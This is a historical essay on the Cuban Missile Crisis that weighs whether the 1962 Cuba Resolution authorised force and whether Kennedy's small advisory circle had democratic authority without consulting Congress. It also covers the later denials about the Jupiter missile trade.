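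That evening Kennedy and McNamara also raised with a few leaders a separate power to call up reservists while Congress was out of session. In 1961, during a quarrel over Berlin, Congress had let the president call up as many as 250,000 men. That authority had expired, and many of the men called up had complained about leaving their jobs and families. McNamara now proposed a lower limit and a period from about 1 October to the end of February. Dirksen advised him to justify the request by "the developments in Cuba", because people at a Labor Day picnic in Illinois the day before had wanted to talk about nothing else. Rusk hoped that quick and quiet passage would impress Moscow. Russell promised to get the bill through but expected some controversy in an election year.

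Mansfield introduced the reserve measure on 7 September. Republican leaders immediately began a campaign for much tougher action against Cuba, according to Naftali and Zelikow. Congress granted the authority before it adjourned, but by then the debate was about what the United States should threaten to do.

Kennedy went further on 13 September, in a statement that Senator John Sparkman of Alabama later read into the Congressional Record (1962). He listed the developments that would bring an American response, including any danger to Guantánamo, to passage through the Panama Canal or to the lives of Americans at home, and the possibility that Cuba might become "an offensive military base of significant capacity for the Soviet Union". In any of these cases, he said, the country would do "whatever must be done". He still did not name the means, but he had promised to act against the kind of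 weapons that the U-2 photographed a month later. Hulme thinks he was trying to calm Congress, which was considering a resolution of its own.

The administration wanted a resolution without legal force. Simple resolutions, passed by one house, and concurrent resolutions, passed by both, do not go to the president for signature or become law. Congress insisted on a joint resolution, which the president signs into law. Hulme reports that Congress wanted to end constitutional arguments over who controlled the armed forces, and any confusion about American policy if missiles appeared.

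The Senate Foreign Relations and Armed Services committees wrote the text together. They heard Rusk and a Defense Department official on Monday 17 September, worked privately on the wording on Tuesday and approved it on Wednesday with the votes of all 33 members. The House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously adopted the same words the next morning. Sparkman admitted that not every member was satisfied with every phrase.

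Russell presided over the joint meetings, but Sparkman's account does not show whether Russell kept out language that delegated power to the president. Sparkman said that members had suggested a number of changes and adopted some of them, without saying who had proposed what. He referred curious senators to the transcript of the closed session, which they could read in the committee room. His speech shows only that Russell, like everyone else, accepted the final wording.

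During the Senate debate on 20 September, Saltonstall said he was glad that the resolution expressed "the determination of the United States" and not merely the "sense of Congress", because members were interpreting the will of the people in support of whatever action the president took. He thought its main purpose was to make this support clear to Havana and Moscow. George Smathers of Florida said that the Constitution left the final decision to the president, who would be "comforted" to know that Congress backed any firm action he chose. Clifford Case of New Jersey asked for an assurance that the resolution would not limit the country's freedom of action, and Sparkman replied that he regarded it as a reaffirmation. These senators wanted to strengthen the president's position, but none of them described the vote as giving him a power he lacked.

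Sparkman asked his colleagues to put aside any doubts about whether the text went "too far or not far enough" and speak with one voice. For the same reason, Smathers held back two resolutions of his own that were more specific. The Senate passed the joint resolution that day by 86 votes to 1, according to Voteview's *87th Congress > Senate > Vote 395*, and the House followed on 26 September by 386 to 7. The few members who voted against it complained that it was too weak.

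### What Congress wrote

The whole text, in U.S. Congress' *Public Law 87-733* (1962), fits on one page. Congress began by citing the Monroe Doctrine, the Rio Treaty and a declaration by the foreign ministers of the American states, who had said in January that Cuba was accepting military help from communist powers outside the hemisphere. It then declared that "the United States is determined" to do three things:

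- Under clause (a), it would prevent the Cuban regime from extending its "aggressive or subversive activities" to any part of the hemisphere by force or the threat of force. It would do so by "whatever means may be necessary, including the use of arms".
- Under clause (b), it would prevent "the creation or use" in Cuba of a military capability that had outside support and endangered American security.
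- Under clause (c), it would work with the OAS and with "freedom-loving Cubans" to support the Cuban people's wish for self-determination.

Clause (a) closely follows Kennedy's statement of 4 September and adds an explicit reference to arms, but it deals with Cuban aggression against other countries. Clause (b) covers Soviet missiles and does not mention arms or necessary means. George Ball, whom Hulme quotes, later recalled that Congress had authorised the president to use any necessary means, including arms, to prevent a dangerous foreign base in Cuba. Ball had combined the means in clause (a) with the purpose in clause (b).

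His memory may still be a fair guide to what most members meant. The United States could hardly have prevented the Soviet Union from building missile bases without being ready to use force. Kennedy had also just promised to do "whatever must be done" about an offensive base, and Sparkman told the Senate that the resolution was entirely consistent with that promise. But clause (b) does not expressly authorise force against missiles in Cuba.

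Congress also gave the president no role in the text, which mentions no president except James Monroe. Congress declared what the United States was determined to do without saying who would decide when or how to act.

### The evidence for authorisation

Hulme's best evidence that the resolution counted as authorisation comes from people who relied on it during the crisis. Early that week, McCone wrote in his notes on the blockade option that the president would be depending on "existing Congressional resolutions for authority". Sorensen wrote that the same option would rest on the Rio Treaty and either a declaration of war or the Cuba Resolution, so he evidently thought the resolution could replace a declaration. Hulme also cites a report that Kennedy said the resolutions of Congress gave him all the authority he needed.

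Kennedy's public words are more ambiguous. In his speech on 22 October he claimed to act under authority "entrusted to me by the Constitution as endorsed by the resolution of the Congress". This most naturally means that the power came from the Constitution and that Congress had approved its use. Hulme can fairly reply that Kennedy also cited statutes in the proclamation, and that the Cuba Resolution was a statute.

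Chayes supports Hulme most directly. He had testified on the resolution in September. He was in Paris during the legal discussions of 18 and 19 October, but helped to write the proclamation after he returned. At a press conference on 23 October he named the joint resolution as one of the sources of law for the quarantine. He told Congress in 1970 that it had "fully" authorised the president to act as he did, and that the president had relied on that authorisation. In 1988, he told a committee chaired by Senator Joseph Biden that Congress had passed the resolution anticipating this very event.

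The statement from 1962 matters more than the later ones, because Chayes made it before the Vietnam War made such resolutions bitterly disputed. In 1988 Chayes also claimed that Kennedy had recited his power as commander in chief but had not acted on it. This goes too far, because Katzenbach had relied on the Constitution as well as on statutes, and Kennedy put the Constitution first in both the speech and the proclamation.

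Members of Congress later treated the resolution as having authorised force. During the debates over Vietnam, Senator Robert Byrd said that Congress had given "advance authorization for military action" in the missile crisis, and Stennis took the same view. Senators writing the 1973 report on the War Powers Resolution endorsed the "area resolutions", in which Congress had stated its position on the use of force in a particular region, as precedents for authorising force without a declaration of war. They listed three that were still in effect, on Formosa, the Middle East and Cuba. Congress had already repealed a fourth, the Tonkin Gulf Resolution.

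The Office of Legal Counsel reached a similar conclusion in two 1970 opinions, which classed the Cuba Resolution as authorisation for the president to take military action. In 2001 the office grouped the crisis with the Gulf War as cases in which Congress had authorised the use of troops but the president denied needing its permission. The office advises presidents, who benefit when a loosely worded resolution counts as consent, so its agreement is weaker support for Hulme than it first appears.

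Contemporary reporting is useful because the reporters did not yet know about the missiles. On 20 September the New York Times reported on its front page that the resolution would sanction the use of force if necessary, and the next day it again called the measure an endorsement of force. Congressional Quarterly went further in a summary of the crisis, writing that Congress had "authorized" Kennedy to take whatever actions were necessary.

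### The evidence against

Hulme concedes that the resolution would probably not count as authorisation if Congress passed it today. Section 8 of the War Powers Resolution requires a law to "specifically authorize" the use of force, and "the United States is determined" does not seem to do that. He points out that this requirement did not exist in 1962, and he says the wording was vague for diplomatic reasons. The administration did not want to appear to be planning an attack on Cuba, because that might have encouraged the Soviets to send missiles there. This is a plausible reason for the mild wording, but the wording still does not grant power.

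Congress had been clearer in 1955, when it "authorized" President Eisenhower in the Formosa Resolution to use the armed forces as he judged necessary to protect Formosa (now usually called Taiwan) and the Pescadores islands. The Middle East resolution of 1957 is closer to the Cuban one. In it, Congress declared that the United States was "prepared to use armed forces" to help a country that asked for assistance against communist aggression, but only "if the President determines the necessity". In the Tonkin Gulf Resolution of 1964, Congress approved the president's determination to repel attacks on American forces and added that the United States was prepared, "as the President determines", to use force to defend its treaty partners in Southeast Asia.

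The comparison supports both sides. Congress used the word "authorized" for the use of force only in the Formosa Resolution, but scholars usually accept the other two resolutions as authorisations, so the lack of that word is a poor reason to exclude the Cuba Resolution. However, all three identified the president as the person who would decide whether to use force, and the Cuba Resolution did not. The reserve measure of the same month also differs from the Cuba Resolution, because McNamara had asked for a definite power with a maximum number of men and an end date.

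Some members thought the resolution was a way to send a message. On 26 September John Dowdy of Texas told the House that the Constitution gave the president ultimate responsibility for foreign policy, but that Congress had a right and a duty to express itself. He called the resolution a "protest" to Khrushchev, made because the executive branch had not protested officially, and said that members had no alternative but to support it, "weak though our protest may be" (*Expressing the Determination of the United States with Respect to the Situation*, Congressional Record, 1962). As another example of Congress expressing itself, he cited an amendment by which the House had tried to cut off foreign aid to countries whose ships carried supplies to Cuba. Rusk was objecting to that amendment, which would have taken a choice away from the administration.

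Carleton King, a New York Republican, said on 1 October that the resolution did not begin to offer adequate remedies. He had a newspaper article by LeClair Smith, of Plattsburgh, New York, reprinted with his remarks in the Congressional Record's *Cuba Resolution* (1962). Smith complained that Congress had accepted the Soviet presence in Cuba and promised force only if aggression spread beyond the island. Smith had evidently noticed that the reference to arms was in clause (a).

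King and Smith wanted the government to do more, but their views are weak evidence against authorisation because a person can think a grant of power inadequate and still regard it as a grant. Dowdy's speech is harder for Hulme to explain, since a man who thought he was authorising a war would not normally call it a protest. However, he was only one of 386 members who voted yes, and others may have taken the vote more seriously.

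Kennedy's word "endorsed" probably describes the resolution best. Congress had committed the country by law to preventing a dangerous Soviet military base in Cuba, and many people at the time understood that this might mean using force. But Congress had not said that the president could start a war. Anyone who believed, as Katzenbach did, that Kennedy already had the power to order a blockade could treat the endorsement as confirmation, but someone who believed that only Congress could grant that power would have to infer much that clause (b) does not state.

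### Pressure from Congress

Hulme's second argument, which does not depend on the resolution's legal status, is that Congress pushed Kennedy towards a strong response. He thinks it "far from clear" that Kennedy would have brought the world so close to nuclear war without that pressure. Bundy recalled that after the vote no president could have denied that the United States was determined to keep such missiles out of Cuba. He thought an overwhelming majority of Americans and their representatives would have demanded the action Kennedy had promised. McNamara's remark that the missiles were mainly a domestic political problem also supports this argument. Hulme adds that both Kennedy and his brother Robert said Congress would have impeached the president if he had not acted.

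The campaign continued after Congress passed the resolution. Clare Boothe Luce, a former Republican member of Congress, published an article on 30 September recalling that Kennedy had used Cuba against Richard Nixon in the 1960 presidential campaign. She said that he naturally wanted to keep it out of the congressional elections. A Pennsylvania Republican had the article reprinted in the Record under a heading that called the government's performance in Cuba a "Profile in Indecision", a play on the title of Kennedy's book *Profiles in Courage*. When the U-2 found the missiles two weeks after the article appeared, the elections were three weeks away.

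Hulme is right that the pressure mattered, but Kennedy had made much of the commitment himself. He issued his first warning on 4 September, more than two weeks before the Senate voted, so the resolution cannot have caused it, though Republican criticism very probably did. Congress then built on his promises, and he could not easily retreat from a position that both houses had made into law.

The claim about impeachment is probably an exaggeration. The Democrats held a large majority in the House, which alone can impeach a president, and Congress was not due to return until January. Both brothers also later had reason to describe the decision as unavoidable. Still, the 386 votes for the resolution included most of the president's own party, so Kennedy could reasonably fear that Democrats as well as Republicans would turn against him if he accepted the missiles.

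Congressional pressure explains much less about which action Kennedy chose than about why he acted. It made it very hard for him to do nothing, but most of the members who spoke to him about it wanted something stronger than a blockade. Had he simply followed them, he would have ordered an air strike or an invasion. He was also weighing other dangers, above all Berlin and the chance that a strike would leave some missiles able to fire. Hulme's evidence fits a narrower conclusion, that Congress helped to rule out doing nothing and left Kennedy to choose among the other options.

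### Consent to force and consent to the blockade

A member of Congress who voted for the resolution may have agreed that the president could use force against missiles in Cuba, but that is different from agreeing to a naval blockade on 22 October. Neither house voted on a blockade, because the question before them in September was hypothetical. The administration had told them there was no sign of offensive missiles on the island. Members had no estimate of how soon such missiles would be ready, how many an air strike would destroy or how many Americans might die in a landing.

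Their consent still had value, because a legislature can approve a purpose and let the commander in chief decide how to achieve it. Smathers and Saltonstall seemed content to do that. Hulme uses the vote to reject the claim that the crisis left Congress no chance to act, since Congress had authorised action three weeks earlier. On his reading, however, the same text would have covered an air strike on Soviet crews or an invasion with 250,000 men as easily as the quarantine. Congress would have consented in advance to almost every military option that the ExComm considered, without expressing a preference between them.

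Russell's response shows that a senator could consent to the use of force without consenting to the president's plan. He had presided over the committees that wrote the resolution and was one of its strongest supporters. When he heard the plan on 22 October, he demanded "stronger steps", History News Network reports. He did not object to Kennedy using force without another vote, but he thought Kennedy had chosen the wrong kind of force.

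The resolution offers even less support for the terms on which the crisis ended. During the Senate debate Dennis Chavez of New Mexico, who had visited an American air base in Turkey sixty miles from the Soviet border, asked how the United States could justify that base while objecting to the Russians in Cuba. Sparkman answered that the Americans were in Turkey for defence and at the Turkish government's invitation. Five weeks later Kennedy secretly promised to remove the Jupiter missiles from Turkey. He also publicly promised not to invade Cuba, which fit awkwardly with the commitment to "freedom-loving Cubans" in clause (c). He did not ask Congress to approve either promise.

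## The case that the circle lacked democratic authority

Even if Kennedy had the legal power to order the blockade, his critics argue that he had no democratic authority to decide on it as he did. A small group that he had chosen himself accepted a risk of nuclear war on behalf of everyone else. Kennedy later put the chance of war at between one in three and even. A full nuclear exchange might have killed 100 million Americans, at least as many Russians and millions of Europeans. Voters had elected only two of the ExComm's thirteen members, and one of them, Lyndon Johnson, missed the weekend meetings at which Kennedy settled on the blockade.

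The complaint about Congress depends on the difference between notifying legislators and consulting them. A president notifies them when he tells them what he has decided, and consults them when he asks for advice he could still follow. On 22 October Kennedy listened to Russell and Fulbright for over an hour. But he had reviewed the text of his speech the day before, his envoys had already briefed the main allies, and he was due on television at seven. To take Russell's advice, he would have had to cancel the broadcast with 25 minutes to go. Allison (1976) writes in *Making War* that Kennedy "decided first and told them after". Allison, a Harvard political scientist, did not mean this as a criticism, since he thought the need for secrecy and speed made consultation impractical.

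Allison also describes an earlier president who had to act while Congress was away. In 1801 Tripoli, a North African state that lived partly by seizing merchant ships, declared war on the United States. Jefferson sent four warships but ordered them to take only defensive measures, because Congress had not authorised more. When Congress met that autumn, he asked for wider authority and promptly got it. Kennedy had far less time before he had to act, but he did not ask Congress for a vote even afterwards.

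### Schlesinger's exception

Arthur Schlesinger, a historian who had worked in Kennedy's White House, wrote *The Imperial Presidency* in 1973, during the Watergate scandal. He argued that since the Second World War presidents had taken over decisions about war that under the Constitution they were meant to share with Congress. But he defended what Kennedy did in October 1962. Jaime and William (2004), two students who summarised the book for a university course, quote the main passage. Schlesinger thought the crisis was unique in the post-war years because it did combine the pressures of "threat, secrecy, and time" that officials claimed were typical of the nuclear age. In every other crisis, he wrote, the argument for a president acting alone was much weaker.

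Schlesinger thought the harm came from what later presidents made of the episode. In a passage that Allison quotes, he wrote that Kennedy's action "should have been celebrated as an exception" but "was instead enshrined as a rule". He believed that this idea of the presidency had led the country into disaster in Vietnam. In 1965 Johnson began regular bombing of North Vietnam and sent in combat troops, although there was no emergency threat to the United States. If that decision did not belong to Congress, Schlesinger argued, then no important decision about war did.

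Others have thought the crisis a bad model. *The Missile Crisis* (Nathan, 2011) objects to the general rules people drew from it, including the rule that domestic politics matters little in managing a crisis. According to the United States Institute of Peace's summary of his essay, the historian Eliot Cohen called the crisis unrepresentative of other post-war crises and argued that success made the small circle around Kennedy and Johnson overconfident, with disastrous results. Schlesinger himself had helped to create the legend. *The Cuban Missile Crisis*, a chapter from a book critical of Kennedy, opens with his earlier praise for a performance "so brilliantly controlled, so matchlessly calibrated" that it dazzled the world. The chapter then calls the decision to approach nuclear war irresponsible.

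There is some direct evidence that the exception became a precedent, since in 2001 the Justice Department was still citing its 1962 memorandum on the blockade. The evidence for a link to Vietnam is weaker, because the belief that presidents could go to war without Congress was older than the crisis. Truman had acted on it in Korea, and Schlesinger had defended him at the time. The constitutional scholar Edward Corwin mocked Schlesinger as one of the "high-flying prerogative men". In 1955 Sam Rayburn, the leading Democrat in the House, worried that the Formosa Resolution might imply that Eisenhower lacked the power to act without it. The missile crisis probably made an existing doctrine more attractive, but Johnson might well have acted as he did without the crisis.

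Schlesinger's position also leaves open who decides whether a case is exceptional. In practice the president does, and he has a strong incentive to decide that it is. Schlesinger thought the War Powers Resolution imposed unsound restraints, and he wanted presidents to give Congress a "genuine, if only junior partnership" in foreign policy. His main safeguard was therefore a president with good judgement. He trusted Kennedy's judgement, but as a former aide he was not a neutral observer.

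### Fisher and Ely on Congress

Louis Fisher's main example is Korea. When Congress put the United Nations Charter into American law in 1945, it required its own approval for any agreement to supply troops to the Security Council. Five years later, Fisher writes, Truman sent troops to Korea without asking Congress before or afterwards. Fisher argues that membership of an international body doesn't remove the need for a vote in Congress.

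This argument is about Korea, but it also applies to the vote in the Organization of American States (OAS). Kennedy's government worked hard to get the Latin American members, including the dictatorships of Haiti and Paraguay, to approve the quarantine. Those governments voted on the quarantine itself, while Congress had voted only on a general statement about Cuba three weeks earlier. By Fisher's reasoning, the OAS vote could not make up for the missing vote in Congress, even if it helped Kennedy under international law.

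John Hart Ely, a constitutional lawyer, put more of the blame on Congress. The Justice Department's *Legal Assessment of the War Powers Resolution* (1993) quotes his view that since 1950 Congress had been "dodging its constitutional duty" to decide whether to send troops into combat. Ely was explaining why Congress passed the resolution, not October 1962, but the meeting of 22 October fits his description. Russell and Fulbright demanded an invasion, yet no congressional leader is known to have asked for a vote on one. Kennedy would have carried the responsibility if an invasion had gone badly.

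Ely's criticism also makes the Cuba Resolution seem weaker evidence of democratic consent. Schlesinger objected that Congress had approved hostilities in the Formosa Resolution "without knowledge of the specific situation in which they would begin". The same is true of the Cuba Resolution.

### Dahl on guardians and Scarry on the bomb

Robert Dahl, a political scientist at Yale, made a broader objection in *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* (1985). He argued that Americans had in effect handed nuclear policy over to guardians, Plato's name for rulers whose superior knowledge entitled them to govern. Defenders of such an arrangement say that ordinary citizens do not understand the subject. Dahl answered that the decisions require more than technical knowledge, because someone must also judge how many deaths are worth risking and for what purpose, and no training makes a person an expert on that.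 He added that the specialists know less than they seem to, because nobody has ever fought a war in which both sides used nuclear weapons.

Dahl was writing about nuclear policy in general, but the ExComm illustrates both of his points. McNamara told the congressional leaders on 22 October that some 8,000 Soviet personnel manned the Cuban bases. According to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on Cuban Developments* (1963), McCone estimated in January that 17,000 remained after the missiles had left. Soviet records that became available thirty years later put the October figure at about 42,000 and showed that the force had nuclear warheads for short-range weapons that could have hit an invading army. The advisers weighed an invasion without knowing either fact. On the moral question, the group had to decide how much risk of catastrophe to accept to remove the missiles, a judgment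 that running the Treasury or the CIA did not qualify anyone to make.

But Dahl's argument shows only that the advisers had no special right to decide, not that a larger group would have decided better. The congressional leaders knew even less than the ExComm about the Soviet forces, and they formed their opinions after an hour with the president, while the advisers had six days.

Elaine Scarry, a literary scholar at Harvard, argued in *Thermonuclear Monarchy* (2014) that nuclear weapons are incompatible with the Constitution. In her view, a country could once go to war only if Congress declared the war and enough of the population was willing to fight it. She connects the second requirement with the right to bear arms in the Second Amendment. A president with nuclear weapons needs neither form of consent and can kill millions of people on his own order. Wills (2010), in *Bomb Power*, makes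 a related historical argument that possession of the bomb gave presidents vast power and became the model for secret government in other fields. Wills also thinks the government built the bomb unconstitutionally.

Both writers are describing a lasting change since the 1940s, and Kennedy's speech is a better example of it than the blockade, which needed ships, crews and money that depended on Congress. In the speech, he announced that the United States would treat any nuclear missile launched from Cuba against any country in the Western Hemisphere as a Soviet attack, requiring "a full retaliatory response upon the Soviet Union". The Cuba Resolution contained nothing like this. Kennedy had publicly committed the country to nuclear war if such a missile was launched, and he had done so without a vote. After a launch, Congress would have had no time to reconsider the commitment.

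### What officials told Congress in 1963

On 25 January 1963 Rusk and McCone briefed a subcommittee of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in closed session. The subcommittee's chairman, Wayne Morse of Oregon, had asked for the briefing after the New York Times reported that Soviet forces were still building up Cuba's defences. Fulbright, Hickenlooper, Humphrey and Mansfield, who had all heard Kennedy's plan on 22 October, attended, as did Stennis. Morse had refused to let absent senators send their assistants because he feared leaks, and Mansfield said he would stop attending if the rule changed.

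When senators asked about the Jupiter missiles, Rusk denied that their removal had any connection with the settlement of the crisis, according to a summary of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee transcript. He described it as part of a general modernisation of NATO forces. Yet Rusk himself had proposed the secret promise to the Soviets to remove the missiles on 27 October. McCone, who testified with him, had not been in the room when Kennedy approved it.

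McNamara also denied a deal to Congress, according to the Wilson Center's *The Jupiter Missiles and the Endgame of the Cuban Missile Crisis*. A list published by The Black Vault shows that he gave classified testimony on Cuba to the Senate Armed Services Committee on 22 February. Several senators did not believe the denials, and Stennis was convinced there had been a trade. The administration took care not to encourage the idea. The Wilson Center reports that on 30 March the State Department reminded its embassies in Ankara and Rome to avoid any "fallacious comparison" between the removal of the Jupiters and the Soviet withdrawal. The embassies were not to help journalists photograph the removal.

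The National Security Archive's *The Cuban Missile Crisis Cover-Up* (2022) describes a wider effort that included the denials. On 28 October Kennedy telephoned the three living former presidents and misled each about the terms. That winter two journalists close to him, Charles Bartlett and Stewart Alsop, published an account of the crisis in the Saturday Evening Post, in which an unnamed official accused Adlai Stevenson, who had openly proposed a trade, of wanting "a Munich". The historian Gregg Herken concluded that Kennedy had written the phrase into a draft himself. Herken's evidence is Alsop's letters and interviews with Alsop's family, since Alsop said the marked draft had been burned.

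Schlesinger wrote that secrecy gives a government the power to withhold, to leak and to lie. Kennedy's administration used all three over the Jupiter missiles within four months. Critics consider this worse than the six days of secrecy in October, which had a definite military purpose and ended when Kennedy went on television. They argue that by January the Soviets already knew about the promise to remove the missiles, so Rusk was hiding it from the Senate, the American public and the allies. The senators were also doing what the Constitution expects of them by questioning officials after the event, and they could not hold the government to account for terms they did not know.

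A false account of how the crisis ended could also distort later decisions. Washington Monthly points out that Johnson, who had argued in the ExComm for removing the missiles from Turkey, was not told of the promise to do so. It suggests he may have gone into Vietnam believing Kennedy had won by refusing to compromise. This is a guess about Johnson's thinking, but the public certainly heard that the Soviets had backed down without hearing what they had received in return.

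Some of the officials who knew about the promise defended it in 1982 in Time's *The Lessons of the Cuban Missile Crisis*. They said it could not have been a "deal", because Kennedy already wanted the missiles out of Turkey. Bernstein, in *Cuban Missile Crisis*, calls it a "hedged promise", which is fair, since Robert Kennedy offered no written commitment. But Rusk told the senators there was no connection at all, which was false even if the promise was hedged.

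The better defence is that the promise depended on secrecy, and the missiles were still in Turkey in January. If Rusk had admitted the truth, even in a closed session, the Turkish government might have heard of it and refused to cooperate. This could justify declining to answer, and perhaps even a false answer, until the missiles left that spring, but not the years of denial that followed.

Congress later tried to prevent secret commitments of this kind. A committee set up in 1969 under Senator Stuart Symington found that presidents had made large promises to foreign governments in private and played them down in public. In 1972 Congress required the executive to send it every international agreement within sixty days. Sensitive agreements went only to the foreign affairs committees. Congress extended the rule to oral agreements in 1978. Kennedy's officials would presumably have argued that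 the rule did not cover an assurance, because it was not an agreement.

### The rule on consultation

In November 1973 Congress passed the War Powers Resolution over Nixon's veto. Section 3 requires the president "in every possible instance" to consult Congress before he sends forces into hostilities or into a situation where hostilities are clearly imminent. He must then keep consulting regularly until the forces leave. The law does not define "consult", but the House Foreign Affairs Committee wrote in its report on the bill that the word meant more than "merely being informed". The decision had to be pending, and the president had to ask members for their advice and, in appropriate cases, their approval. He also had to take part in person and make all relevant information available.

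The meeting of 22 October would probably have satisfied the words of section 3. Kennedy met the leaders before he sent ships into a likely clash, since the navy did not begin to enforce the quarantine until the morning of the 24th. He came in person and asked for their opinions. But he would have failed the committee's test on the most important point, because he had already made the decision. He did not ask for approval, and the leaders received incomplete information, since nobody told Vinson that the Joint Chiefs opposed the blockade. Kennedy could also have talked to some leaders earlier, as American officials had done with British intelligence officers on the 19th.

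Kennedy did better at the continuing duty to consult, since he met the leaders again that week. By the House committee's standard, however, the 1963 denials would have been a serious failure to give the leaders the relevant information.

The rest of the law would have made little difference. Kennedy would have had to report to Congress within 48 hours and end the operation after sixty days unless Congress approved it, but the quarantine lasted only 27 days. Without a declaration of war or a specific statute, the law recognises a president's power to use force only in a national emergency created by an attack on the United States or its forces, and the missiles in Cuba were not an attack. Allison notes that an earlier Senate version would have let a president act to "forestall" one, which fits October 1962 much better. However, the final text replaced the Senate's binding list with a general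 statement of policy, and the 1973 Senate report treated the Cuba Resolution as sufficient authorisation anyway.

Presidents have not accepted the War Powers Resolution as its sponsors hoped. In 1984 Cyrus Vance, a former secretary of state, complained in *Striking the Balance* that a president had recently ordered troops to Lebanon, Grenada and Central America "without prior consultation with the Congress". The Congressional Research Service's *The War Powers Resolution* reports that every president since 1973 has considered the law's central features unconstitutional.

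Consultation has another weakness as a remedy. Allison asks whether a few members of Congress in the room could have given Kennedy the institution's approval, and they plainly could not. Russell could speak for himself and perhaps predict how the Senate would vote. In the 1970s Senator Alan Cranston drafted a stronger rule, requiring a president to get the consent of a majority of a small committee of congressional leaders before using nuclear weapons first. Its members would have held many of the same offices as the men Kennedy briefed on 22 October, but they would have voted on the decision. A small circle would still have decided for everyone, although voters would have chosen all its members and the president could not have dismissed them.

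### The replies

Defenders of Kennedy can answer that the decisions were made by him, an elected president, and not by the circle. He overruled the Joint Chiefs on the air strike, and on 27 October he accepted the trade over the objections of most of his advisers. This is a good answer to the complaint that unelected people took the country to the edge of war, but it does not address the complaint that Kennedy did so without Congress, which the Constitution also gives a role in decisions about war.

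Allison also gives Kennedy's likely response to that. As the winner of a national election, the president considered himself "more representative than all of them together". Allison calls the ExComm a "partial equivalent" of what the framers of the Constitution intended, because its members spoke for defence, diplomacy and intelligence. The comparison does not work very well because, as Allison explains, the framers gave the president and Congress separate constituencies so that each could resist the other. McNamara and Rusk could argue with Kennedy, but they held their jobs at his pleasure. Kennedy's election also cannot settle how far his powers went, because voters had elected him to an office with limited powers.

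Congress's support for Kennedy after the speech is also weaker evidence than it looks. Hulme reports that by 23 October about fifty members from both parties had sent messages to the White House, all backing the president. The New York Times also reported unanimous support. But fifty is less than a tenth of Congress, and these members were responding to a policy Kennedy had already announced to the world. Few politicians would have attacked him that night. Some who supported him in public, including Russell, still wanted an invasion.

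Congress would very probably have approved the quarantine if Kennedy had asked. But Allison thinks it would also have approved Johnson's war in Vietnam in 1965, and critics rightly do not accept this as an excuse for Johnson's failure to ask. A vote requires members to hear the arguments and share responsibility for the decision, and they cannot do either when the president only predicts their answer.

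The midterm elections of 6 November gave voters a chance to respond only fifteen days after the speech. Kennedy's party gained seats in the Senate and lost only a few in the House, a good result for a president's party at midterm. Alexander Wiley, who had called for a blockade in September, lost his seat. But Kennedy was not on the ballot, other issues decided many races, and he died before he could run again. An election also comes too late to correct a decision that leads to nuclear war.

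The voters also did not know all the terms of the settlement they were judging. On 29 October the Soviet ambassador gave Robert Kennedy a letter in which Khrushchev referred to the agreement on Turkey. Kennedy returned it the next day, one week before the election. According to the ambassador's report to Moscow, which the National Security Archive quotes, Kennedy said that if such a document ever appeared it could do "irreparable harm" to his political career.

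## Would telling Congress earlier have led to war?

Kennedy's defenders say that if he had told the leaders of Congress during the week, the secret would have got out or the leaders would have pushed him into attacking Cuba, and the result could have been war. Much of the argument about his authority depends on whether they are right. Neustadt justified the president's power by the need for secrecy and speed, so his case is much weaker if Kennedy could safely have consulted a few senators. If consultation could have led to nuclear war, few people would want it, which would weaken the critics' case. Even if Congress had already authorised force in September, as Hulme believes, its leaders could have helped to decide how much force to use, provided that consulting them was safe.

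### What a leak could have cost

At the first meeting, on the morning of 16 October, Dillon worried that warning the allies and the public would get the United States "wide out in the open" and force the Soviets to say that they would retaliate for any attack, according to the transcript at the John F. Kennedy Library. He thought a quick strike, with a statement that nothing more would follow, might give them a chance to back off. Taylor had a simpler military reason for secrecy, which was to catch the missiles above ground and destroy them without warning.

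That evening Edwin Martin outlined a private message that would give Castro 24 hours to act against the Soviet bases. Rusk admitted that Castro might use the time to bring up mobile anti-aircraft weapons, according to the JFK Library's *Off the Record Meeting on Cuba* (1996). The reconnaissance flights, which Kennedy depended on all week, were also at risk. In an estimate of 8 October, Sherman Kent predicted that the Soviets and Cubans would make every effort to shoot the aircraft down if Kennedy publicly announced flights over Cuba. The estimate appears in the CIA's *Part I*, a collection of documents from the weeks before the crisis.

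Most of these fears concerned an air strike, and surprise mattered less as the strike lost support. Even the officers who wanted a strike came to accept giving some warning. On 19 October Taylor told the other chiefs that Robert Kennedy expected a surprise attack to bring accusations of another Pearl Harbor, and asked whether they would accept a 24-hour delay to inform the allies. The heads of the Air Force and the Navy said yes, and Taylor agreed, according to the State Department's *Notes from transcripts of JCS meetings, October 19*. The next day he told the president that the armed forces could live with a day's notice if it was politically worthwhile. The president doubted that giving more than seven hours' notice was worthwhile.

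If the chiefs could accept telling several foreign governments a day before an attack, they had little military reason to object to telling a few senators at the same time. Fear of what the Soviets might do could justify silence until the weekend, but it is a weak explanation for making congressional leaders wait until the last two hours on Monday.

The blockade needed surprise even less, because Kennedy's speech would give the Soviets two days' warning before the navy stopped any ship. A leak would still have hurt, because Khrushchev could have announced the missiles himself and called for talks before Kennedy had explained why he objected to them. Kennedy might then have lost some allied support, but that would have done much less harm than a missile fired at an American city.

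Two of Kennedy's senior advisers were willing to go public early. On the first morning, Rusk thought the government would have to announce the discovery that week, and he wanted a few days to consult the allies. McCone (1962), in *Memorandum by Director of Central Intelligence McCone*, proposed around October 17 that the United States notify the American public and the world, and then attack if Khrushchev and Castro failed to act at once. He wanted a massive strike, so he evidently thought the United States could announce the discovery and still have military options.

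### Who could keep the secret

In a memorandum in the CIA's *Part II*, Carter recorded that on the evening of 15 October he released the news only to the members of the United States Intelligence Board, which brought together the heads of the intelligence agencies, and to their immediate commanders. *Thursday, October 18, 1962* (Naftali, Zelikow and May, 2001) notes that Kennedy kept up appearances by spending most of the 17th on a campaign trip to Connecticut, and that he was still concealing the crisis when he came back.

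On Saturday afternoon Bundy told the council that pressure from the press was becoming intense. He suggested announcing the photographic evidence soon, to hold off reporters until the president could speak. No congressional leader knew about the missiles yet, so whatever the reporters had heard or guessed came from somewhere else. Telling a senator that evening would have added to the risk of a leak, but the secret was unlikely to last much longer anyway.

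An earlier briefing would have been riskier. Members of Congress were in the last weeks of a campaign in which Cuba was a leading issue, and a Republican who learned of the missiles on the Tuesday would have had to keep secret the best proof that his party had been right about Cuba.

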